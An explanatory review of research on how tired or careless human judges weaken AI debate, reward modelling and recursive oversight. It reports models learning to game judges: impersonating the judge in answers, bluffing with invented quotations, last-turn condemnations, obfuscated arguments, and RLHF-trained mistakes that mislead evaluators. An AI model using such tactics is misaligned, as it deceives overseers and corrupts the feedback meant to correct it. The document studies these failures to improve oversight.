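A debater usually can't tell whether a judge is tired, so a tactic has to raise its chance of winning on average, across tired and alert judges. Suppose padding an argument raises that chance by 20 percentage points when the judge skims and lowers it by four points when the judge reads closely. Padding then helps on average if judges skim more than one debate in six. Where judges write comments between rounds, a debater might also learn to recognise a lapse in attention, such as when a judge asks about evidence the debater has already quoted.

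No published study seems to have trained debaters against human judges who were tired or had stopped trying. The available evidence comes from human debaters who tried dishonest tactics on human judges, an experiment with manipulative speeches planted in AI debates, and AI systems trained against AI judges.

### Deflection, framing and ambiguity

A debater can hide a weak step deep in a long argument, where a judge who is skimming won't reach it. The debater can also structure the argument confusingly, so that the judge has to keep several claims in mind to notice that two of them conflict. A debater can also leave a question unanswered and count on the judge to forget it, or make an argument with more steps than anyone has time to check.

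Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues saw several of these tactics in human debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. An honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a wrong answer to a tricky physics question, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Crowdworkers rushed through the task, but the debates were also unreliable with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

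Dishonest debaters ignored or pretended not to understand questions they didn't want to answer, then asked new questions of their own. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. Tired judges would probably find this harder, although the team did not compare tired judges with fresh ones.

Dishonest debaters also did well when they spoke first and set the framework. They broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made true statements about each part. The honest debater had to spend the debate attacking this framework instead of building a case.

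Ambiguous words caused similar trouble. A debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to ten, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each part is true if "between" includes 5, but the total then counts 5 twice. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" could include the trapped air in one step of an argument and leave it out in the next. A judge would notice the change only by comparing the two steps.

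### Arguments too costly to check

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues could not solve a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a wrong answer, and neither debater knows which step is false. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge cannot use this objection to tell a flawed argument from a correct one.

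In formal logic, a debater can easily build a long argument with a single false assertion that is hard to find. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong because F is false. Exactly one assertion is therefore wrong, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend each assertion with two more in a similar way, and after five rounds there are 32 assertions, only one of them false.

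A judge who checks three of the 32 at random finds the false one 9% of the time. Checking six raises this to only 19%, so a fresh, diligent judge does only a little better. The OpenAI team constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and could not find a feature that reliably distinguished them from honest arguments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way around the problem. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. A second, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part to debate next. The estimator never has to locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities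 of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that collapses if any one of its 32 assertions is false doesn't look stable in this sense.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes another protocol in which the opponent doesn't need to know which part of the argument is wrong, but only has to understand the argument well enough to pick parts that could change the outcome. Both results are mathematical. In the one attempt to train the prover and estimator end to end, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that the two AIs settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Their starting model had a billion parameters, far fewer than the systems a developer would want to oversee, so larger models might do better.

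These methods reduce a long argument to one small claim, which takes less attention to judge than the whole argument. But the verdict on that claim can decide the entire debate, so a single lapse by the judge can let the wrong debater win unless the rules allow for mistakes.

### Manipulated debates about detective stories

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues used four short stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect readers had found most suspicious. Each side described the case, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but were not allowed to invent any.

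The four manipulations changed only one side's accusation and rebuttal:

- Anchoring: the debater kept returning to the facts from its opening speech.
- Verbosity: it used more words and added a supporting reason.
- Jargon: it used legal, forensic or technical language.
- Fallacy: it relied on a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

The researchers applied each manipulation to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, in two versions each. This gave 64 manipulated debates, and one unmanipulated debate per story brought the total to 68.

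Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The manipulated side gained an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only about 75 people saw each kind, and none of the four effects was statistically significant. The experiment is decent evidence that manipulation works in general, but it doesn't show which kinds work.

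The gain may also depend on which speaker uses the manipulation. Judges chose the first speaker's side 71% of the time in unmanipulated debates, 67% when the first speaker used a manipulation and 50% when the second speaker did. On these figures, only the second speaker benefited, but the 71% is imprecise because only 72 people judged unmanipulated debates.

Judges were right about 51% of the time, no better than chance, whether or not the debate contained a manipulation. The manipulations helped the true side as often as the false one, so they did not lower overall accuracy. These debates were also unusually hard because the researchers had chosen innocent suspects who looked guilty, so the truth had little advantage even without manipulation.

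Speaking order seemed to matter more than manipulation. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. This fits the OpenAI team's experience that whoever sets the framework has an advantage.

However, the order stayed the same in every version of a story, so the comparison is between two stories in which the correct side spoke first and two in which it spoke second. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest, and the correct side seems to have spoken first in the two easiest. Some or all of the apparent effect of order could therefore come from differences between the stories. Running each debate in both orders would show how much of it does.

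Few judges recognised the manipulations. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had seen a manipulated debate said it contained bias, but so did 49% of those who had seen an unmanipulated one. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation. Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). They may have resisted the manipulation because they noticed it, or rejected that side for other reasons and called it biased afterwards. They were no more accurate than other judges, which makes sense because the manipulated side was right half the time.

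The 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of an average manipulation attempt. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none the other way. They also told the AI which manipulation to use, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn these tactics through training.

The researchers did not vary fatigue or hostility either. They required judges to spend a minimum time on each speech and excluded some of the least attentive, so the result applies to fairly attentive people. Someone who skims might be more impressed by jargon and length, but might also never read the passages that contain them.

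### When the opponent points out the tactic

In a debate, the honest side can expose a manipulation, which ought to make manipulation less effective. Liu and colleagues did not really test this. When they rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original argument and could not point out the padding or jargon.

A reply helps most when the judge can check it quickly. A judge can verify "I have asked twice which definition my opponent is using" in seconds. The OpenAI team made such replies easier by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the later stages of the debate. In the human experiments, a teammate could play the copy. If the opponent had changed what "between" meant, its answer might differ from the copy's, and the honest debater could quote both. The questioning happened outside the main debate,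 so the judge had to read only the contradiction.

Pointing to a specific piece of evidence may help too. In one detective story, the best clue to who stole a necklace was the marks high heels had left in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who based their verdicts on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many judges who went wrong had focused on another suspect's large pockets. In the easiest story, however, judges who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than the rest.

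Other replies take more of the judge's attention than the tactic they answer. Suppose a dishonest debater makes ten doubtful claims in 200 words, which take 50 seconds to read. Refuting all ten at 60 words each would need 600 words, or two and a half minutes of reading. A judge who stops after 300 words will see only five refutations, and one who ends the debate early may see none. The honest debater could answer just the two most important claims, but the opponent can then say that eight remain unanswered.

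Criticism may not help if the judge doesn't check it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve programming or logic problems, a second criticise the answers and a weaker third judge them. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and once a critic was present, the judge checked the answers much less often and summarised the criticism instead of verifying it. A tired person might do the same, since accepting or dismissing a criticism is easier than checking it, but the study did not test people.

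### What AI systems learn from AI judges

Developers can train against an AI judge for thousands of debates at little cost, so most evidence on learned exploitation comes from such judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes small models that were trained, without an opponent, to convince an AI judge that their answers to school maths problems were correct. With one judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. With the most easily fooled judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

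The wrong answers that judges accepted could look ordinary. One was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. Better judges were generally fooled less often, though this pattern comes from 12 combinations of model and judge. If the same is true of people, training could exploit a judge more when a lapse makes them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

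Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents a model from exploiting its judge. They trained a Google model on harder maths problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. Without an opponent, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A fixed model can't get tired, so the solver had learned to write answers that made the judge check less.

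Adding a critic that won whenever the solver lost largely prevented the solver from exploiting the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak instead of declining. Slower training may explain part of the delay in exploitation, because Kenton and colleagues used a lower learning rate for debate and trained the solver on only half of each batch.

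In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Its criticisms grew much longer, and it won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference. Late in training, it rarely conceded, whatever its instructions.

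The judge that Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened is the nearest equivalent to a withdrawn one. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to under 50 words, so it was unlikely to work out the answer itself. The critic then learned to bluff. It invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question and wrote in capitals for emphasis, and these tactics easily swayed the judge.

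Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debates with the normal judge and no reply, though the solver also started writing in capitals and accusing the critic. In early tests with the normal judge, a reply had made no difference. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from further replies, perhaps because their critics had not been trained to win and so had less incentive to bluff.

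Critics can still win by exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which a critic learned to fool the judge with baseless criticisms, even as the solver's answers became more accurate. In the longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in the final turn, when nobody could respond.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating many answers and keeping those a weak AI judge rated highest. On programming problems, this lowered accuracy, and adding a critic and then a reply reversed the decline. But on formal proofs, adding the reply made wrong answers more successful. The main results cover only 28 questions across three kinds of task.

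Training debaters to win does not always favour deception. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an AI judge became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* likewise found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Both papers used questions about stories, where an honest debater can often find a passage that supports the right answer.

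A debater may know the right answer and still fail to persuade the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic learned to recognise wrong answers reasonably well when rewarded for it, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or its verdicts too hard to change.

Human judges probably wouldn't fall for every trick that works on an AI judge, such as writing in the answer that the judge is convinced. But they have other weaknesses, which debaters could learn to exploit through a reward model.

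## What do tired and withdrawn raters do to a reward model?

The data used to train a reward model usually record which answer each rater chose, but not how carefully they chose it. If careless raters guess, the gaps between the model's scores shrink, but the answers mostly stay in the right order. If they share a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, the order can reverse.

### From choices to scores

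Most developers turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward, and assumes that a rater's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's.

A difference of 0 means that raters split evenly, and a difference of 3 means that they choose A 95% of the time. Training fits the difference to the raters' choices, so if they chose A 80% of the time, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

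Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, objects that the formula reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste to one number, even though people's preferences shift as they label and depend on the framing. The formula also has no term for effort, so a four-second choice counts as much as a ten-minute one.

Suppose attentive raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, but 30% of raters have stopped trying and guess. The dataset then shows a preference of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71%, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. A still scores higher, because guessing only pulls preferences towards 50% and can't reverse the order if there are enough labels. But the developer needs at least twice as many comparisons to be equally sure of the order.

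In another pair, the longer answer is slightly worse, so attentive raters choose it 45% of the time. If the other 30% of raters choose it 80% of the time, it wins 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 55.5%, of the comparisons in the dataset. Its reward goes from 0.20 below the other answer's to 0.22 above.

| What 30% of raters do | Attentive raters' preference | Recorded preference | Gap without careless raters | Gap with them |
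|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| Guess | 99% | 84% | 4.60 | 1.68 |
| Pick the longer answer 80% of the time | 45% for the longer | 55.5% | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Pick the longer answer 80% of the time | 20% for the longer | 38% | −1.39 | −0.49 |

The length shortcut reverses only fairly close pairs, where attentive raters choose the longer answer between 37% and 50% of the time. Guessing shrinks strong preferences the most. Even if every attentive rater prefers A, the reward gap can't exceed 1.73 when 30% of raters guess, so the reward model would understate how much better a safe answer is than a dangerous one.

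*One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested, though not always in the same direction. One older model was no better than chance at recognising correct answers of ordinary length, but often preferred them when they were padded. Some newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. A developer who corrects for skimming can therefore create the opposite bias, and a length bias doesn't prove that raters skimmed.

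### How much carelessness a reward model tolerates

Researchers usually test a reward model's tolerance for wrong labels by swapping some of them, which marks the rejected answer as the winner. A guess is right half the time, so if 30% of raters guess, they do the same damage on average as swapping 15% of labels.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons after randomly swapping up to half the labels. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the average reward gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping about 33% did so for one with 2 billion. These rates are equivalent to roughly a third and two-thirds of raters guessing. The dataset already contained errors, so the total error rates were higher. Commercial reward models are much larger and may tolerate more errors.

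The damage hardly showed in accuracy, the measure developers usually report, which is how often a reward model scores the preferred answer higher. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two answers' scores, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, about 11% of test pairs changed order. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

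The reward models' own scores were misleading too. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained with half the labels swapped did no better than random picking, as measured by a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the score it gave its chosen answer kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

Random swaps also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With half swapped, the labels contained no information, but the ranking of answers still correlated with length at 0.39. Raters can't have caused this, because the swaps were made without regard to length. A model with little to learn from its labels probably relies on simple features of the text instead. Random carelessness may therefore cause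 a systematic error in the reward model, even though it would average out in a simple vote.

Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, almost no useful signal remained, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Tired raters presumably make more mistakes on close pairs, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. But Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, and a rater who guessed would get half of them right. The result is therefore a better guide to raters who use a shortcut that consistently picks the worse of two similar answers than to raters who guess.

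Other experiments also show that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy stayed largely unchanged until a high proportion of labels were swapped, while the models' predicted preferences moved towards 50%, as the Bradley–Terry arithmetic implies. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were arbitrary, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532, close to chance, when all were.

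The tolerance for noise has a limit. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured the performance of the trained language models. Below 30% noise, another ten points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points, but above 40% it could lower performance by 20 to 30.

The same study found that three types of noise did similar harm when they were equally frequent, which seems to conflict with the idea that systematic errors are worse. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated raters who consistently scored too high or too low, and found that systematic errors did more harm. But that system predicts the scores themselves, so an overgenerous rater distorts what it learns. When two answers are compared, equal generosity to both cancels out, and an error has to favour one kind of answer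 to reverse their order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* likewise found that a uniform shift in how raters used the scale did almost no harm.

### Raters who don't object to a swapped choice

A developer might hope to catch careless choices by asking raters to explain them. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a switch.

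Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The other 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because participants made their choices before the swap and an ordinary rating platform would have recorded them correctly. The page also showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare the two. Criticising the displayed answer without saying it was the wrong one counted as a failure to notice.

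Failing to object doesn't prove inattention either. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation described the answer the person had chosen, so they had presumably read it. They may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, or written from memory without reading the new page. In 21%, the explanation described the substituted answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it". The people who wrote vague explanations seem the most likely to have withdrawn, but someone can choose carefully and still write a lazy explanation.

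*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports direct evidence that people notice more than they say. The researchers asked 41 people to choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards picked out 84% from a sheet of all the pairs, with few false alarms. They also identified about five in six of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils widened, a sign of surprise, at both reported and unreported swaps. Nine of the ten people who said nothing during the experiment explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

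A chance to win a €50 coupon did not significantly change how often people reported swaps, but this is weak evidence about effort. The prize depended on choosing the better picture, not on reporting swaps, and each group had only about 20 people. Photographs are also easier to remember than two similar paragraphs, so more of Wu's participants may really have missed the change.

Forgetting does not seem to be the whole explanation either. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces, then altered three of each person's ratings. Participants later remembered their exact original rating in 52% of cases where they had noticed the change and 43% where they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

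Swaps would also be a poor way to track fatigue. In the experiment by Grassi and colleagues, people reported more swaps as the session went on, probably because they had become suspicious. A rater who is getting tired could therefore seem more alert.

Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign of unreliable labels. Carelessness could explain this, but so could pairs of responses that were close in quality or real differences in taste.

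### When many raters shift in the same direction

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, model what happens when working conditions change raters' preferences. They define a rater's state to include mood and attention. If a fraction f of labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing an answer by δ, the recorded preference changes by f × δ.

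Both worked cases fit this formula. Guessing lowers an 80% preference by 30 points among 30% of raters, which lowers the overall preference by 9 points. The length shortcut raises a 45% preference by 35 points among the same share of raters, which raises the overall preference by 10.5 points. In one of the paper's own examples, a 15-point change affects 20% of labels and shifts the overall preference by 3 points. That would move an even split to 53% and add about 0.12 to the reward gap.

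Raters who work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same material may also shift together. The paper measures this effect with the standard survey formula for the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

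The correlation makes the average shift harder to detect, but not larger. For an evenly split question, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters and 7.2 points with 48. A three-point shift would be fairly easy to miss with 48.

Training can then turn a small shift in preferences into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually reward the policy for high scores but penalise it for moving too far from the starting model. If the penalty has strength λ, a bias that adds Δr to the reward gap between two answers multiplies an ideally trained policy's odds of giving the favoured answer by exp(Δr/λ). With an illustrative λ of 0.1, a Δr of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3.

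The effect is much larger for the pair in which the longer answer is slightly worse. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often. With λ at 0.1 and only attentive raters, the trained policy would give the longer answer 12% of the time. Adding the raters who use the length shortcut raises this to 90%. With a heavier penalty, λ at 1, it rises only from 45% to 55.5%. Guessing on the pair with the 80% preference makes almost no difference at a λ of 0.1, because the policy gives the better answer more than 99.9% of the time either way.

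Raters' bias on one pair of answers does not necessarily change a model's behaviour in general. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved when training makes a trait more common. They studied flattery, but the result covers any trait. Under light training, a trait becomes more common if the starting model's answers with the trait have a higher average reward than those without it. Under heavier training, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether it does. The change is small if the starting model almost always or almost never shows the trait. Raters who prefer long answers therefore make a policy's answers longer only if their preference outweighs whatever the other raters dislike about those answers.

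Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis. The values of f, δ and ρ are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a shift, or the correlation between raters, in preference data for language models. The evidence that annotation work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters increasingly favour replies that immediately validate the user's feelings, but testing this directly would require developers' records of individual raters. The arithmetic would apply equally to a shift caused by fatigue or skimming, if one exists.

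### Training against people with little time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

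For the programming task, the researchers based the reward on how people checked code. In a pilot, evaluators had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. For the questions, they used two reward models trained on human judgements, one specific to the task and one general.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. Evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model, up from 41% before training. With the general reward model, the rate rose from 47% to 70%. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

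The extra mistakes came from conscientious evaluators working to a deadline. They used the full three minutes for answers from both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. Tired evaluators who ran fewer tests might have missed more errors, but the experiment did not examine this.

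Later work casts doubt on the question-answering results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) attributes much of the effect to errors in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that an estimated 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not for matching the text.

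Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and different prompts. Training now raised accuracy to about 70%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, although the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They still think training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

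In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who can't check a long text in time. On that reading, the reward model resembles a rater who never opens the document, so the question-answering results are better evidence about extreme withdrawal than about ordinary rating. The known flaws in the programming results are less serious, but those results come from only ten evaluators and a model much weaker than current ones.

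### Why agreement can hide a shared error

Developers often check label quality by measuring how often raters agree, which can reveal guessing. On the pair with the 80% preference, two attentive raters agree 68% of the time. If 30% of raters guess, two raters picked at random agree 59% of the time.

The same check does not detect the length shortcut. On the pair in which the longer answer is slightly worse, two attentive raters agree 50.5% of the time. When 30% of raters mostly pick the longer answer, overall agreement barely changes, at 50.6%, but the majority now prefers the worse answer. The withdrawn raters agree with one another 68% of the time, so they look more reliable than the attentive ones. A developer who removed raters for disagreeing with the majority would tend to remove attentive raters first, because attentive raters agree with the majority on this pair only 45% of the time.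 Filtering out inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, can fail in the same way.

The programming evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues show that careful people can share errors too. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another's, but at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated with one another's at only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). They must have made many of the same mistakes, probably because they ran similar simple tests.

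Testing the reward model on labels held back from training doesn't solve the problem if the same group of raters supplied them, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out. On the pair with the length shortcut, a reward model that wrongly prefers the longer answer would match 55.5% of the held-back labels, while one that prefers the better answer would match 44.5%, so the developer would keep the worse reward model.

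To find an error that raters share, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same habits, such as pairs with known answers or verdicts from experts with no time limit. The known-answer pairs must include some in which the raters' shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, gives the wrong result. If the longer answer is right in every pair, raters who pick it 80% of the time without reading will score 80%.

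## Does AI help protect the judge in recursive reward modelling?

Recursive reward modelling should make judging less tiring, because AI assistants help turn one long judgement into many short ones. A judge is less likely to skim one page than a hundred. But short judgements become repetitive, and participants in Mackworth's clock test missed signals that took only a glance to see. A judge can also copy the assistant's answer instead of checking it.

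### The 2018 proposal

In recursive reward modelling, as described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), people first use a reward model to train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided. That assistant then helps them judge a second system, whose work is too long or too technical for them to judge alone. The second system later helps them judge a third, and so on. An assistant could provide a summary, background facts or the solution to a smaller problem that the judge has handed over.

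One example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to give one verdict is slow, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. People can train these assistants because each one deals with a single aspect of the book and writes far less than a novel.

The method works only if judging a result is easier than producing it, and if each assistant's task is simpler than the task it helps to judge. The smaller judgements must also cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses whether the ending follows from the plot, the novelist AI can write any ending without losing reward.

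With each new level, people do a smaller share of the judging and depend more on assistants. Leike and colleagues expected judges to leave details to automated systems they had come to trust. This is sensible if the systems deserve that trust, but otherwise the judge has stopped checking. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the system it helps to train.

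### Splitting a book into short judgements

OpenAI tried something close to recursive reward modelling with novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers cut each book into about 200 passages. A model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained, usually after three rounds of combining. Raters wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries.

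Splitting the work made each judgement much shorter. A rater needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it. Reading a single passage took about two and a half minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another minute and a half. The researchers did not measure whether raters tired less, and shorter judgements do not by themselves shorten a rater's working day.

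At the higher levels, raters compared a summary only with the shorter summaries it combined, not with the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The passage alone didn't make this clear, and the model summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater at the next level would see only the summaries, so even a careful one could approve a new summary that repeated the error.

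Whole-book summaries scored well below any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors building up from level to level. Raters also agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor work at one level made judging harder at the next. Raters might have caught some inherited mistakes by consulting the original text, but the models could take in only short texts, and the extra reading would have used up some of the time saved by splitting the task.

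Careless raters probably caused few of these errors, since OpenAI paid them by the hour and a second rater often reviewed their work. The experiment therefore shows how mistakes, mostly the model's own, pass up to higher levels, but it provides little evidence about what tired raters would add.

### Raters who receive AI-written criticism

An assistant can also point out flaws for the rater to confirm. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked raters to find faults in summaries. Some raters saw up to eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. When someone else had deliberately planted a flaw, raters found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. About the same share of criticisms was valid in both groups (71% and 73%), so the raters with help don't seem to have adopted the model's criticisms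 indiscriminately.

The AI's help improved the results without reducing the work. In an earlier version of the experiment, raters took 6.3 minutes per summary whether or not they were given eight criticisms. With four criticisms they took 5.8 minutes but found fewer faults than with eight.

Assisted raters edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted from the model. They adopted about as many criticisms as unaided raters found in total, and submitted about 50% more than unaided raters overall, so they must have written roughly half as many of their own as unaided raters did. The model may have made their points first, or they may have stopped looking once they had something to submit.

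Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving criticisms to raters who were comparing two answers, which is how developers usually collect preference data. Criticisms written by people made these raters measurably more accurate. Criticisms written by the model made them faster, but the gain in accuracy was so small that it could be due to chance. The strong result is about finding faults, so it may not carry over to choosing between answers.

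Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a stronger critic on code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each item, yet the critic found more of the planted bugs than they did. When reviewers started from the critic's comments, they often kept or deleted them but less often edited them or added their own.

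The deletions show that many reviewers were still checking the critic's comments. Reviewers working with the critic produced fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic alone, but their reviews were no more complete. They contributed mainly by filtering the critic's comments, and a reviewer who has stopped trying can skip that work by keeping every comment.

Criticism can also expose earlier lapses. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless and showed a reviewer those in which the critic had found a problem. The reviewer agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second rater who saw no criticisms judged supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. McAleese and colleagues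 also caution that critics could introduce new consistent biases while removing human ones.

### How lapses accumulate

Suppose the verdict on a long economics report depends on 20 smaller judgements, all of which must be right, and nothing catches mistakes. If raters get each judgement wrong 2% of the time, the verdict is right with probability 0.98^20, or 67%. If tiredness raises the error rate to 5%, that probability falls to 36%. A developer could easily miss the rise from 2% to 5%, because detecting it by the usual statistical standards would take about 590 known-answer items from early in the session and another 590 from late in it.

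Redundancy helps a great deal if raters make their mistakes independently:

| Arrangement | Chance the whole is right at 2% error | Chance at 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per judgement | 67% | 36% |
| One rater per judgement, and the verdict survives one mistake | 94% | 74% |
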